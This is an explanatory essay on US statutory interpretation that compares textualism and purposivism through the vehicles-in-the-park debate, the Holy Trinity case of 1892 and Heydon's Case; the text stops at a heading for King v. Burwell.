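# Textualism, purposivism and the absurdity doctrine: applying statutes to unforeseen facts

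## Statutes, courts and the cases nobody foresaw

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Courts apply it, often for decades, to situations its makers never pictured. Deciding a case from the enacted words is called statutory interpretation, and in the United States two schools dominate it, textualism and purposivism. Textualists think judges should apply the meaning a reasonable reader would have given the enacted words in context. Purposivists think judges should read the words to carry out the statute's purpose, and may depart from their usual sense to do so. Two doctrines limit both schools. Under the absurdity doctrine, a court may depart from clear words when applying them would give a result no reasonable person could approve. Under the rule of lenity, a court reads an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

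### From bill to courtroom

A federal statute begins as a bill, which a member introduces in the House of Representatives or the Senate. A committee usually studies the bill, sometimes rewrites it, and sends it to the full chamber with an explanatory report. Members debate and amend it. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the bill ordinarily becomes law when the president signs it or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The process produces committee reports, transcripts of debates and discarded drafts, which lawyers call legislative history. Congress does not enact this material, and judges disagree about how far they may rely on it.

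The words that come out are usually general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, this is often deliberate: Congress may want a rule broad enough to catch what it cannot foresee, or may mean to leave the details to an agency. Vague wording can also be the price of a compromise. And sometimes Congress simply did not think of the situation. Whatever the cause, a court cannot send the parties home for want of a clear instruction. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1821 that judges must decide a case, with whatever doubts, once someone brings it before them. (At an argument in 2017 Justice Samuel Alito called one provision "gibberish" and asked whether there was a point at which the Court could say that it meant nothing.)

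The sources a judge may draw on depend on the kind of law at issue. In the common law, the body of law that courts have built up through their own decisions, judges reason from earlier cases, fairness and public policy, and adjust the rules as they go. When applying a statute, most American judges describe themselves as the legislature's faithful agents. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make law, so Congress chooses the policy and the judge carries it out, even if the judge disagrees with it. In a 1979 dissent, for example, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that he would have been inclined to vote for the majority's result as a member of Congress, but could not join it as a judge because it contradicted the explicit language of the act.

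Some scholars reject the view that courts should act as the legislature's faithful agents. Guido Calabresi, later a federal judge, argued that courts should have authority to revise outdated statutes much as they revise the common law, and William Eskridge has argued that a statute's meaning properly evolves as courts apply it to circumstances the legislature did not anticipate. Textualists and purposivists both accept faithful agency, and both claim that their method is more faithful. But even when an instruction is clear, an unexpected situation may force an agent to choose between obeying its words and serving its purpose, and the ideal of fidelity does not settle which to prefer.

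The letter of a rule is what its words convey, apart from what the rule was for. Its purpose is the problem it was made to solve or the aim it serves. Legislative intent is what the lawmakers meant or would have wanted. Courts often use "purpose" and "intent" interchangeably, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but they differ in an unforeseen case, one whose facts the lawmakers did not have in mind. The federal judge Learned Hand observed that legislators often had no intent about the case that later came to court, since "it had not occurred to their minds". Purpose can still be relevant, because a reader can ask whether the new facts belong to the problem the rule addresses, even if no legislator considered them.

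Courts also use canons, which are rules of thumb or presumptions for reading statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) divides them into semantic and substantive canons. Semantic canons concern how people use language; for example, a word in a list takes some of its meaning from its neighbours. Substantive canons, such as the rule of lenity, favour certain outcomes.

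### No vehicles in the park

The standard example of the problem is an imaginary rule forbidding anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it in a 1957 lecture at Harvard, published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart was answering the American legal realists, who had stressed how much judges choose and how little rules dictate. He partly agreed with them. He argued that general words must have some standard instance that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate by rules at all. For "vehicle," the automobile is such an instance. Around this core of settled meaning is what Hart called a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. Logic cannot classify these, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and will decide partly by a view of what the law ought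 to be. But Hart argued that the penumbra is not the whole of the law, and that a judge can apply the rule to core cases without any such view.

Lon Fuller of Harvard challenged the idea of a core in his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), published in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that automobiles seem an easy case only because everyone already sees roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot, so people consult the purpose without noticing. Fuller then imagined that some local patriots want to mount a truck used in the Second World War, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, and that other citizens who think the memorial an eyesore invoke the rule against it. He asked whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra.

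The legal scholar Frederick Schauer revisited the exchange fifty years later in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). He pointed out that the truck is a slightly unlucky example, because a truck fixed to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, in which case the conflict disappears, though people do speak of disabled vehicles. His more serious objection is that Fuller's example counts against Fuller's theory. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of citing the rule. The truck makes trouble because "vehicle" already has a meaning that covers trucks, before anyone asks what the rule is for.

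Hart and Fuller each seem to be partly right. A rule's words can settle whether it covers a case without help from its purpose, as Hart held, but the result can be wrong, as Fuller held. Hart later conceded that a legal system could define the core of a rule by its purpose instead of its language. On Schauer's reading, the remaining disagreement is whether a legal system must do this, as Fuller believed, or merely may. If it merely may, then each legal system has to choose how far judges should follow purpose and defend that choice, and the American schools are rival proposals for how to choose.

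### When the words cover too much

A rule is overinclusive when its words cover cases outside its purpose. The memorial truck is such a case, assuming it is still a vehicle and the rule exists for quiet and safety, since a parked monument threatens neither. Fuller's second example is clearer. A statute makes it a misdemeanor, with a five-dollar fine, to sleep in a railway station, and the obvious target is people who use the benches as a bed for the night. At three in the morning, an officer arrests a passenger who is sitting upright and gently snoring while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger was asleep, so he cannot escape the statute by disputing the meaning of "sleep".

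An ambulance coming for an injured jogger is usually put in the same class, but it is a harder case. If the purpose of the park rule is quiet, an ambulance with its siren on violates both the rule's words and its purpose. The reason to let it in is a different and weightier aim, saving a life. The ambulance falls outside the mischief the rule addresses only if the purpose is described more broadly, as the welfare of people in the park. Schauer draws a related distinction between Hart and Fuller. Hart's concession extended to the purpose of the particular rule, and he would probably have objected to a judge who set aside both the words and that purpose for the sake of justice or good policy at large. Fuller, who thought that law as a whole has a purpose, would have minded less. So an appeal to purpose is incomplete until someone specifies how broadly to describe that purpose.

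A court can remedy overinclusion by reading an exception into the rule or by giving its key word a narrower sense. Fuller suggested reading "sleep" as something like spreading oneself out on a bench or floor to spend the night. Textualists would apply the words to the truck and the passenger and leave any exception to the legislature, unless the result is bad enough to count as absurd. Purposivists would exempt both if the evidence shows that the rule had a different aim. Psychologists have studied by experiment how people without legal training resolve such conflicts.

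### When the words are unclear

The truck can at least be called a vehicle, but whether an electric scooter is one depends on which of three senses of "meaning" is used. The literal meaning of a word is everything its dictionary senses can cover, which includes the scooter if a vehicle is defined as a means of conveyance for people or goods. The ordinary meaning is what competent speakers would normally take the word to convey in a sentence of that kind, and speakers may well disagree about the scooter (researchers have since run surveys on what people count as a vehicle). The contextual meaning is what the word conveys given the rest of the statute, including its title and neighbouring provisions, and the setting. If the next section of the park's rules sets a speed limit for bicycles on the paths, "vehicle" presumably does not include bicycles, which suggests that the scooter may be permitted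 too.

Schauer separates two sources of such doubt. One is ordinary vagueness, which a drafter can foresee. Anyone writing a rule that drivers must use headlights after dark knows that dusk will cause arguments. The other is what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, the possibility that even a precise word will become vague when something unexpected turns up, however carefully the rule is drafted. The philosopher J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

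In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained why lawmakers leave such cases undecided, using an example close to the scooter, an electric toy car. He wrote that lawmakers have two handicaps. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also partly unsettled. When the makers of the park rule banned cars, they decided that peace in the park was worth the loss of cars. They did not decide whether to give up some of that peace for the pleasure of children in electric toys, because the question had not come up. On this view, the makers left no answer for a judge to find, so the judge has to choose by asking whether the new thing resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter.

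Fuller would settle that choice by purpose, and canons are supposed to settle some of it by rule. Hart thought that canons could reduce uncertainty but never end it, since they are themselves made of general words that need interpreting. Baude and Sachs (2017), in *The Law of Interpretation*, are more hopeful. They draw an analogy to an English contract dispute of 1864 over cotton due to arrive on a ship named *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and each party meant a different one. There was no fact about which ship the contract "really" meant, but modern American contract law has a rule for such disputes, which depends on whether either party had reason to know what the other meant. Baude and Sachs argue that canons with a valid legal pedigree work the same way for statutes, so that existing law often supplies an answer where the language yields no single one. This helps only as far as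 such rules exist and agree, and canons sometimes conflict.

To decide whether the scooter is a "vehicle", textualists look for the best reading of the word, based on its usage at the time of enactment, the surrounding provisions and the semantic canons. Purposivists ask which reading better serves the rule's purpose, and are more willing to consult the legislative history to identify that purpose.

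### When the words cover too little

If the court decides that a scooter is not a vehicle, scooters can still enter and knock down a child. If the rule was meant to protect people on foot, it is then underinclusive, meaning that its words miss a case its purpose covers. Fuller also gives an example of this. A second man comes to the railway station with a blanket and pillow and settles down for the night, and the officer arrests him before he falls asleep. The statute was aimed at people like him, but its words do not cover him because he has not slept.

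Early American judges, following English practice, spoke of the "equity of the statute", which let a court extend a law beyond its words to suppress the mischief behind it. Fuller's reading of "sleep" also extends the law, since it covers settling down "as if to spend the night". Under that reading, the man with the pillow is guilty and the passenger is not. Convicting the man with the pillow is harder to accept than excusing the passenger, because he could have read the statute, stayed awake all night and still been fined five dollars.

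American courts have sometimes refused to extend a statute to facts that plainly fit its purpose. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which Schauer thinks was almost certainly the source of Hart's example, the Supreme Court considered whether a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines applied to an airplane. Applying it would have served the law's purpose, since a stolen airplane is as much a theft problem as a stolen car. The justices agreed that "vehicle" could literally include an aircraft, but held that in everyday speech, and in the context of that statute, it meant things that move on land.

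Textualists leave such a gap for the legislature to fill. Purposivists are more willing to stretch a word to cover the case, though the Congressional Research Service reports that most modern purposivists treat the text as a limit on what they may do.

### Overlooked, or considered and left in

In the ambulance example, the town council's minutes might show that nobody at the meeting mentioned ambulances. They might instead show that a member proposed an exemption for them and the council voted it down, because crews could carry a stretcher in from the gate and members feared that one exemption would lead to more. The sign at the gate is the same in both cases, and so is the mismatch between the ban and the injured jogger's welfare. But in the second case the council settled the question that Hart says lawmakers usually leave unsettled, so a judge who lets the ambulance in is overruling the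 council.

A court often cannot tell whether the legislature chose a result or overlooked the case. Legislative history may be contradictory or may not address the question, and a provision that looks like a blunder may be a concession that one side demanded for its votes. Textualists therefore apply the words the same way whether or not anyone foresaw the case, reasoning that the legislature enacted the words and not its expectations. Purposivists hold that a choice the legislature demonstrably made is binding, but that if it overlooked the case, a court may ask what the statute's purpose requires.

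The line between the two is also hard to draw in principle, as *Bostock v. Clayton County* showed in 2020. A federal statute of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of an individual's sex, and the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender violates it. The employers objected that few people in 1964 would have expected this. The majority answered that "the limits of the drafters' imagination" were no reason to disregard the text, and that an application Congress did not anticipate shows the breadth of a statute, not its ambiguity. The Court also asked how many people must have foreseen an application, and by what date, for it to count as expected. Gay and transgender employees had begun filing complaints under the statute not long after it passed. Another question was how specifically to describe the application. In the park example, a council that argued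 about bicycles foresaw small wheeled things that people ride but did not foresee an electric scooter, so whether the scooter was an unforeseen case depends on which description the court adopts.

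## The Holy Trinity case of 1892

When American lawyers have argued about whether a legislature overlooked a case or deliberately left it within a statute, they have most often argued about a church's contract with an English clergyman. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, decided in February 1892, Justice David Brewer wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the contract fell within the words of a federal statute but that the statute did not forbid it. Textualists treat the decision as an example of what judges should not do, while several of their opponents defend its result. According to Krishnakumar's *The Hidden Legacy of Holy Trinity Church* (2009), the law professor Philip Frickey told his students that it is "the case you always cite when the text is hopelessly against you".

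### The contract and the lawsuit

The first section of the Alien Contract Labor Act of 1885 made it unlawful for any person or corporation to prepay a foreigner's passage, or in any way assist or encourage his migration, under a contract made beforehand "to perform labor or service of any kind" in the United States. In September 1887 the Church of the Holy Trinity in New York contracted with E. Walpole Warren, then living in England, to serve as its rector and pastor. He came and took up the post.

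The Ann Arbor Register, in *A Novel Case*, reported that a Mr. Kennedy, president of the St. Andrew's Society, had called on the collector of customs to prosecute the church's officers. Kennedy argued that since the government enforced the law strictly against all other workmen, it should also enforce it against men who laboured in the pulpit. Others may have had different motives. Gales and Solan (2020), in *Revisiting a Classic Problem in Statutory Interpretation*, mention evidence from the time that the church colluded in the suit, hoping to have the law declared unconstitutional. Blatt (2009), in *Missing the Mark*, writes that the union leader Samuel Gompers told a congressional committee the prosecution was part of an effort to bring the law into "odium and ridicule".

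The government sued for the act's penalty, which the U.S. Supreme Court later gave as $1,000, and initially won. The Ann Arbor Argus reported in *Foreign Clergymen Embargoed* in May 1888 that Judge Wallace held that the act applied to ministers, though Congress may not have intended it to, and that the court had to obey its plain language.

### What the Court conceded

Brewer agreed with the lower court that the statute's wording covered the church's hiring of its rector. He wrote that a rector serves his church, and that the relation implies labour on one side and pay on the other. He also noted that Congress had used both "labor" and "service", and had added "of any kind" as if to guard against a narrow reading.

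The act's fifth section weakened the church's position. It exempted professional actors, artists, lecturers and singers, along with personal and domestic servants. It also let employers bring in skilled workmen for industries not yet established in the United States, if they could not find them otherwise, and it let individuals help relatives and friends to settle. It did not mention ministers. Under a familiar canon, anything missing from what looks like a complete list of exceptions stays under the general rule. Brewer acknowledged "great force" in this reasoning.

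Some scholars now think he was wrong to concede that the letter of the act covered Warren. Daniel Listwa, in *The Congressional Record as a Dictionary*, looked up how members of Congress used the phrase "labor or service" in 1884 and 1885, leaving out the debates on the act itself. He found three debates, and in each the speaker seemed to mean work paid by wages. Webster's dictionary of 1828 listed "settled clergymen" among people who drew salaries, and labourers among those who earned wages. If "labor or service" meant waged work, Warren was never within the letter of the act. Gales and Solan reach a similar result from older law. The Constitution's clause on fugitive slaves uses the phrase "Service or Labour", and in the statutes they searched, the phrase referred to the work of slaves and indentured servants until the 1860s, and to low-paid contract labour towards the end of the century.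 They add that "lecturer" was also a title for a junior clergyman in the Church of England, so the exemption for lecturers in the act's fifth section may already have covered some clergy.

Three debates are a small sample, and the fifth section poses a problem for both arguments. If the act banned only manual labor, Congress would hardly have needed to exempt artists and singers, as Gales and Solan acknowledge. Drafters do sometimes add unnecessary exceptions out of caution, but Brewer's concession still looks reasonable on the text. The case matters because that concession meant he had to justify departing from words he thought clear.

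### The spirit of the act

His justification began with what he called a "familiar rule". Under this rule, a statute does not reach conduct that its letter covers if the conduct lies outside its spirit and its makers' intention. Brewer denied that this let judges substitute their own will for the legislature's. Legislators often use general words, he wrote, and the rest of the legislation, the circumstances of its enactment or the absurdity of a result can make it unreasonable to believe that they meant to include a particular act. He cited, among other precedents, the Court's refusal to convict a sheriff of obstructing the mail for arresting a mail carrier on a murder charge. (Such examples also made the opinion a leading authority for the absurdity doctrine.)

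Brewer then had to show that Congress had not meant to include ministers. He started with the act's title, which refers to foreigners under contract "to perform labor" and leaves out "service". He argued that "labor" in common usage does not include preaching, and that nobody reading the title would imagine that Congress wanted to keep ministers out. However, under the two precedents he quoted, both by Chief Justice Marshall, a title could help clear up ambiguity but could not control plain words, and Brewer had just conceded that the act's words were plain.

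Brewer then turned to the problem that Congress had set out to remedy, quoting a judge's summary from an earlier case under the act. Large employers, the judge wrote, had been using agents abroad to ship over many poor labourers, paying their passage in return for a fixed term of work at low wages, and this had lowered other workers' pay. The petitions and testimony before Congress were about these labourers. Brewer wrote that nobody had complained of a surplus of "brain toilers" or said that foreign competition was hurting the market for Christian ministers.

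The most specific evidence was a report from the Senate Committee on Education and Labor. The committee said it would have preferred to replace "labor and service" with "manual labor" or "manual service". It left the bill unchanged because it wanted it passed before the session ended and believed that the wording "will be construed as including only those whose labor or service is manual". Courts had traditionally refused to consult a legislature's internal records, and *Leviathan and Interpretive Revolution* (2014) notes that scholars date the doctrinal acceptance of legislative history to this case. Blatt points out that a leading treatise disparaged legislative history in its 1891 edition but cited *Holy Trinity* in its 1904 edition to approve the use of committee reports.

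Brewer concluded that all these sources showed Congress wanted only to stop "cheap unskilled labor". His evidence does not support that. The committee had written "manual", not "unskilled", and the fifth section allowed skilled workmen in new industries, which implies that the act kept them out of established ones. Blatt notes that glassworkers and other skilled craft unions were the first to lobby for the act. In 1903 Congress changed the wording to "labor or service of any kind, skilled or unskilled", which Blatt regards as definitively rejecting the view that the act covered only manual work. That goes too far, because skilled work, such as glassblowing, can also be manual. The list of exempt artists and lecturers is better evidence against the manual-labour reading, as is a House Labor Committee member's remark that the act would apply to a clerk. Lower courts nevertheless adopted that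 reading. An 1899 decision in the Federal Reporter, for example, followed *Holy Trinity* in limiting the act to manual labour or service.

### The argument from religion

In the second half of the opinion, Brewer argued that, whatever the other evidence showed, no court could attribute to any American legislature a purpose of acting against religion, "because this is a religious people". He supported this with about six pages of quotations and examples, including Columbus's commission, the colonial charters, the constitutions of the forty-four states, the wording of oaths and wills, and the Sunday closing of courts. He concluded that "this is a Christian nation". He then asked the reader to imagine a bill that expressly forbade a Catholic church to hire Cardinal Manning, or a synagogue to hire an eminent rabbi, and asked whether anyone could believe that it would have won a single vote.

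Congress would probably have rejected a bill aimed at clergymen, but a member who opposed such a bill might still have voted for the one before Congress, a general labour law that made no exception for them. Blatt also objects that nothing Brewer cites connects religion with the 1885 act, and suggests that Congress might have resisted an exemption for ministers for fear of having to grant others.

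Later judges and scholars have mostly treated these pages as an embarrassment. Krishnakumar notes that they tend to attribute the pages to "Justice Brewer" personally instead of to the Court. She argues that the passage is an independent ground for the decision and works as a substantive canon, which she calls the "unique national institution" canon. Under this canon, a court presumes that Congress does not mean to burden an institution with a special place in the nation's history. Most substantive canons help a court choose between readings of an unclear text, but Brewer used this one against a text he had called clear. She thinks the nearest parallel is the clear statement rule, which requires Congress to say expressly that it means to override certain principles, mainly constitutional ones. She finds the same kind of argument in four later Supreme Court cases, about baseball, railroads,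 tobacco and Native Americans, none of which cited *Holy Trinity* directly.

On her reading, the second half is sounder than the first in one way, because it exempts only ministers and so there is no need to explain why Congress listed artists and lecturers in a law about manual work. But it also makes the bill's history largely irrelevant, since a presumption of this kind protects the church whether Congress forgot about ministers or never got round to exempting them. It also gives judges wide discretion to decide which institutions qualify.

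### Whether Congress noticed the breadth of the words

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor, attacked Brewer's use of the legislative record in a 1998 article. The Senate committee's 1884 report excused the bill's broad wording by the need for speed. According to Blatt's account of Vermeule's findings, the bill then moved slowly. Its floor manager, Senator Henry Blair, offered several amendments, including an exception for intellectual services, in the hope of a vote before adjournment, but the offer failed and the Senate adjourned without acting. The bill returned in the next session with amendments, but none exempted intellectual work. When the objection was raised in debate that the bill covered skilled labourers, Blair replied that if such people were liable to be imported under labour contracts, "then the bill applies to them". Vermeule concluded that the Court had misread the history, and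 took the case as a warning about how badly courts handle such material.

Blatt agrees with this much, and doubts that the committee's excuse was sincere, since the Senate could have adopted an uncontroversial amendment by a quick voice vote. But John Manning, another critic of the decision, points out that if the bill's supporters had backed significant new exceptions, other senators might have insisted on more, making the bill less likely to pass. So the missing amendment could mean that Congress wanted to cover intellectual workers, or only that nobody wanted to reopen the list of exceptions.

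Chomsky (2000), in *Unlocking the Mysteries of Holy Trinity*, replied that a complete history of the statute and the case shows that the Court's judgment was correct, and that the case is a good example of why courts should consult legislative history. Blatt reports that she too rejects Brewer's reading of that history. She finds instead that ministers were not part of the "contract labor system" that troubled Congress. She thus defines the problem by how employers recruited workers, whereas Brewer defined it by the kind of work they did. Her definition fits the complaints about agents and shiploads of labourers better than "manual labour" does, but it may exempt too many people, because a bricklayer hired by letter by one builder would also seem to be outside that system.

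### The exemption of 1891

Blatt contributes evidence from a statute that Brewer never mentioned. In March 1891, ten months before the Court heard the case, Congress added "ministers of any religious denomination" to the act's list of exceptions. The bill's manager in the House had explained an earlier version of the exemption by referring to the ruling against a New York church. Neither side cited the new law in its brief, and Blatt thinks that Brewer probably did not know of it. The government even argued that if the lower court had misread the act so badly, it was remarkable that Congress had not clarified it when amending it in 1888. Blatt argues that the exemption is better evidence than anything in the opinion because it shows directly what people thought about importing ministers, and that it supports a ruling limited to ministers. In an 1896 case about a chemist, the Supreme Court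 used the 1891 exceptions as evidence of what the original act meant.

Vermeule thought that drawing any inference from the exemption when deciding Warren's case would have violated the 1891 law, because section 12 provided that proceedings already begun "shall proceed as if this act had not been passed". Blatt accepts that the exemption did not govern the case, but denies that section 12 stopped the Court from treating it as evidence. A general law of 1871 already preserved penalties incurred under amended or repealed statutes, so section 12 was needed only for procedure, which the 1891 law had also changed by moving enforcement from the states to federal inspectors. Under Vermeule's reading, Blatt argues, two churches that had hired ministers in the same year would face different law merely because the government had charged one of them earlier, which he calls absurd. The words of section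 12 favour Vermeule, while Blatt relies on its purpose, so their disagreement is much like the one between textualists and purposivists over the 1885 act.

Even if Blatt is right about section 12, the exemption is ambiguous evidence. In 1891 Congress evidently disliked the result once a court had reached it, which fits the idea that nobody had expected it. But adding an exception also suggests that the general words would otherwise apply, as a federal court said in 1903 of the 1891 additions. Blatt himself says the original act "likely covered ministers".

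### Was Warren an unforeseen case?

Brewer ended by saying that Congress had aimed general words at a definite evil and that the words had "unexpectedly" proved broad enough to reach something else. The committee report he had quoted eight pages earlier contradicts this for non-manual workers as a class. The committee had seen that the words might cover these workers, had drafted a narrower phrase, and had left the broad one in.

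He may well have been right about ministers in particular. The exchanges Blatt recounts from the debates of 1884 and 1885 concern skilled and intellectual workers, and none mentions the clergy. Congress had the opportunity to exempt ministers, since it was drawing up a list of occupations and thought of singers, but a missed opportunity is weaker evidence than a decision not to exempt them. In the park example, this is like council minutes that record a discussion of service vehicles in general but never mention an ambulance. As with the electric scooter, whether anyone foresaw the case depends on how specifically one describes it.

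The committee's report raises a further difficulty, because senators could have voted for the same text while expecting different results. The committee told them both that the words were too broad and that courts would read them narrowly. Brewer's reading gave any senator who relied on that assurance what the committee had promised, but it went against any senator who took the words at face value and wanted foreign professionals kept out.

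## Purposivism: reading a statute by what it was made to do

A purposivist can accept that Brewer misread the record behind the 1885 labour act and still defend what he was trying to do. Legislators choose a statute's words to bring about some change, but they choose them in advance, with limited time and foresight, so the words will fit some later facts badly. On this view, a judge who applies the words in a way that defeats their purpose is unfaithful to the people who wrote them. Purposivists would also say that people subject to a law can hardly make sense of it without some idea of what it is for. They have to make sense of it before it can guide them, as Lord Sales (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, observed in a speech.

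Another argument starts from the legislature's authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that it makes no sense to give anyone the power to make law unless one assumes that they make the law they intend to make. Seidenfeld (2020), in *Textualism's Theoretical Bankruptcy and Its Implication for Statutory Interpretation*, builds on this with a thought experiment in which every member of Congress honestly understood a provision to mean X, and no one disputes the evidence. A judge using textualist tools then finds that the most likely public meaning was Y. Enforcing Y would replace the law Congress thought it was passing with the judge's reading. Seidenfeld admits that such a case is unlikely, so it shows that intent can matter but not how often a court could find it.

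### Heydon's Case

Purposivists often trace their method to *Heydon's Case*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in 1584. In the 1530s English religious houses could see that Henry VIII would dissolve them, and some granted very long leases of their land first. A religious college at Ottery in Devon had granted land to a father and son named Ware for their lives. It then leased the same land to Heydon for eighty years and surrendered its property to the king. An act of 1539 made such a lease void if someone else already had an "estate or interest for life" in the land. The Wares were copyholders, meaning they held the land by the custom of the manor and, formally, at the will of its lord. The court had to decide whether they had an estate for life under the act.

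The judges held unanimously that they did, so Heydon lost his lease. In the law report that judy.legal reproduces as *Heydon's Case*, they listed four things to consider in interpreting any statute:

- what the common law was before the act
- what "mischief and defect" the common law had failed to deal with
- what remedy Parliament chose
- the true reason for that remedy

Judges should then adopt the reading that will "suppress the mischief, and advance the remedy". Before the act, religious houses could lease land for any length of time, and the mischief was that they made "long and unreasonable leases" when they expected to be dissolved. Parliament's remedy was to void leases of land that someone else already held, because a house had no need to make a new grant while an old one still ran. Heydon's lease covered land that the Wares already held by copyhold.

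Asking the reason for the remedy keeps judges from reading a statute's purpose too broadly. If Parliament had aimed to stop long leases, that aim would have counted against all of them. But Parliament had voided only certain kinds, and by asking why, the judges found a narrower aim, to prevent two grants of the same land at once. They also held that a statute's general words do not extend to copyholds where this would harm the lord or the tenant.

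Green (2024), in *The Misunderstood History of Interpretation in England*, argues that modern purposivists have misread this history. Early judges had no evidence of how Parliament meant its laws to be read, and little reason to want any. They assumed Parliament was wise and just, so they appealed to its intent to justify the reading they thought morally best. If Green is right, *Heydon's Case* gives little support for seeking what real legislators had in mind, but better supports asking what a sensible lawmaker would have been trying to achieve with these words.

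### Hart and Sacks's method

Two Harvard law professors, Henry Hart (not the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart) and Albert Sacks, developed this approach into a general method in *The Legal Process*, a set of teaching materials that circulated in a "tentative edition" of 1958. A publisher brought it out as a book only in 1994, a decision that Eskridge and Frickey's *The Making of The Legal Process* describes as one of the most unusual in legal publishing.

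Under the purposivist method described in *Interpreting Regulations* (Stack, 2012), a court decides what purpose to attribute to the statute and to the provision at issue, then reads the words to carry out that purpose as well as it can. The court must not give the words "a meaning they will not bear", and it must respect any established policy that requires the legislature to speak clearly on certain subjects.

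The court first looks for a statement of purpose that the legislature enacted as part of the statute, and accepts it if it is usable. Otherwise the court has to infer the purpose, and it assumes, "unless the contrary unmistakably appears", that the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". Much as in *Heydon's Case*, it compares the old law with the new and asks why such people would have made the change. It may also consider how the public understood the problem, what legislative documents show about the general aim, how courts and agencies have since applied the statute, and how the statute fits into the rest of the law.

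The text then serves as a check. Hart and Sacks wanted courts to use dictionaries and canons to find which meanings are linguistically possible, not to choose among them. They expected this check to stop courts from expanding statutes and almost never to force an expansion. In Fuller's railway station, a court using their method would probably excuse the dozing passenger, since "sleep" in a rule about stations can mean settling down for the night. Convicting the man with the pillow is more doubtful, because he was awake and "sleep" may have no possible meaning that includes him.

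Green points out a tension in Hart and Sacks's method. They define purpose by what a reasonable legislature would have wanted, but they also recommend consulting presidential messages, commission reports and the statute's internal legislative history, which are evidence of what actual people wanted. American purposivists have never fully settled which of the two kinds of purpose they are looking for.

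### Whose purpose?

Suppose a town council banned vehicles from the park in 1960, a week after a delivery van hit a child there. Someone now rides an electric scooter into the park. A judge looking for the council's *actual intent* asks what the councillors understood the ban to cover. Seidenfeld's least controversial definition of a legislature's intent is an understanding that every legislator shared. The councillors had no shared understanding about electric scooters, because nobody in 1960 was thinking about them.

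The judge could rely on what the councillors wanted in general, but Seidenfeld himself warns against equating intent with desire. His example is the ban on sex discrimination that the Court later applied in *Bostock*. According to a familiar account, which recent scholarship disputes, southern opponents of the 1964 bill added the ban to make the whole bill unacceptable, and most members would have preferred a bill without it. Even if this account is true, nobody thinks courts should ignore the ban.

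In *imaginative reconstruction*, the judge fills the gap by asking what the lawmakers would have said if someone had put the case to them. The judge may use anything known about these particular councillors. If they had barred bicycles from another park the year before, for instance, they would probably have barred scooters too. But the answer can depend on which facts the judge imagines telling them, and the historical record cannot settle which to include. Councillors who learned only that the scooter has a motor and does fifteen miles an hour might well ban it, but they might not if they also learned that half the town now commutes on one.

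A judge who looks for *objective purpose* asks what aim a reasonable reader would find in the ban, given its words and the circumstances. A ban on vehicles passed just after an accident suggests that the council wanted to protect people on foot from fast machines. A scooter poses some of the same danger, so the ban applies if "vehicle" can include scooters. The judge doesn't need to know what anyone thought of scooters, which is a considerable advantage when nobody foresaw the case. But the purpose the judge finds can differ from the lawmakers' actual aim. Suppose the minutes showed that the councillors had used the accident as a pretext to keep out one trader's ice-cream vans. Under the other two approaches, a judge would probably allow the scooter, but a judge looking for objective purpose would ignore the minutes.

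According to Green, English courts now take the objective approach and usually treat the subjective intentions of Parliament's members as irrelevant. Since *Pepper v. Hart* (1992) they may consult evidence of those intentions, but only if the statute is genuinely ambiguous and the evidence is clear. American purposivists generally look for Congress's actual purpose. Green also distinguishes a minimally reasonable legislature, which uses language sensibly to get what it wants, from a substantively reasonable one, which wants sensible things. A judge who assumes the second kind will tend to find that the statute requires whatever the judge thinks fair.

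Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice until 2022, defended the use of an imagined legislator. According to Seidenfeld, he thought this fiction helps judges remember that elected people wrote the statute for "certain human purposes". Breyer also argued that it makes legislators more accountable, because citizens can understand a law's general purpose and vote accordingly, while hardly any of them could say how a court would apply the linguistic canons. This second argument is more convincing for a famous law on health insurance than for an obscure change to the tax code.

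Aharon Barak, a former president of the Supreme Court of Israel, argues that a statute's words set the range of possible meanings and that the interpreter should choose among them according to the statute's purpose. That purpose has a subjective part, the aims of the actual lawmakers, and an objective part, which includes the basic values of the legal system. As a statute ages, the lawmakers' aims lose weight and the objective part gains it.

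### When circumstances change

William Eskridge gives present circumstances a larger role. In what he calls dynamic interpretation, a statute's meaning depends on how its text, its purpose, established conventions of interpretation and present-day values interact. Judges may consider changes in public values and facts the legislature did not know. If the town has since built cycle lanes through the park and encouraged people to give up their cars, a judge using this approach might allow the scooter even though the 1960 purpose suggests excluding it.

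One of Eskridge's main examples was *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade racial discrimination in employment, but the Court allowed an employer and a union to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Chief Justice Burger dissented, arguing that the result contradicted the act's explicit language. Eskridge argued that Congress in 1964 had expected jobs to open up once deliberate discrimination ended, and that experience had since shown that ending it was not enough.

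This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges are the legislature's agents. Eskridge answers that an agent with long-standing orders has to adapt them when conditions change, as a sensible principal would expect. But the present legislature can amend an old statute itself, and a judge who updates the statute first may make a change that the legislature would have refused. Imaginative reconstruction at least requires the judge to ask what the people who voted for the law would have wanted.

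### *King v. Burwell*

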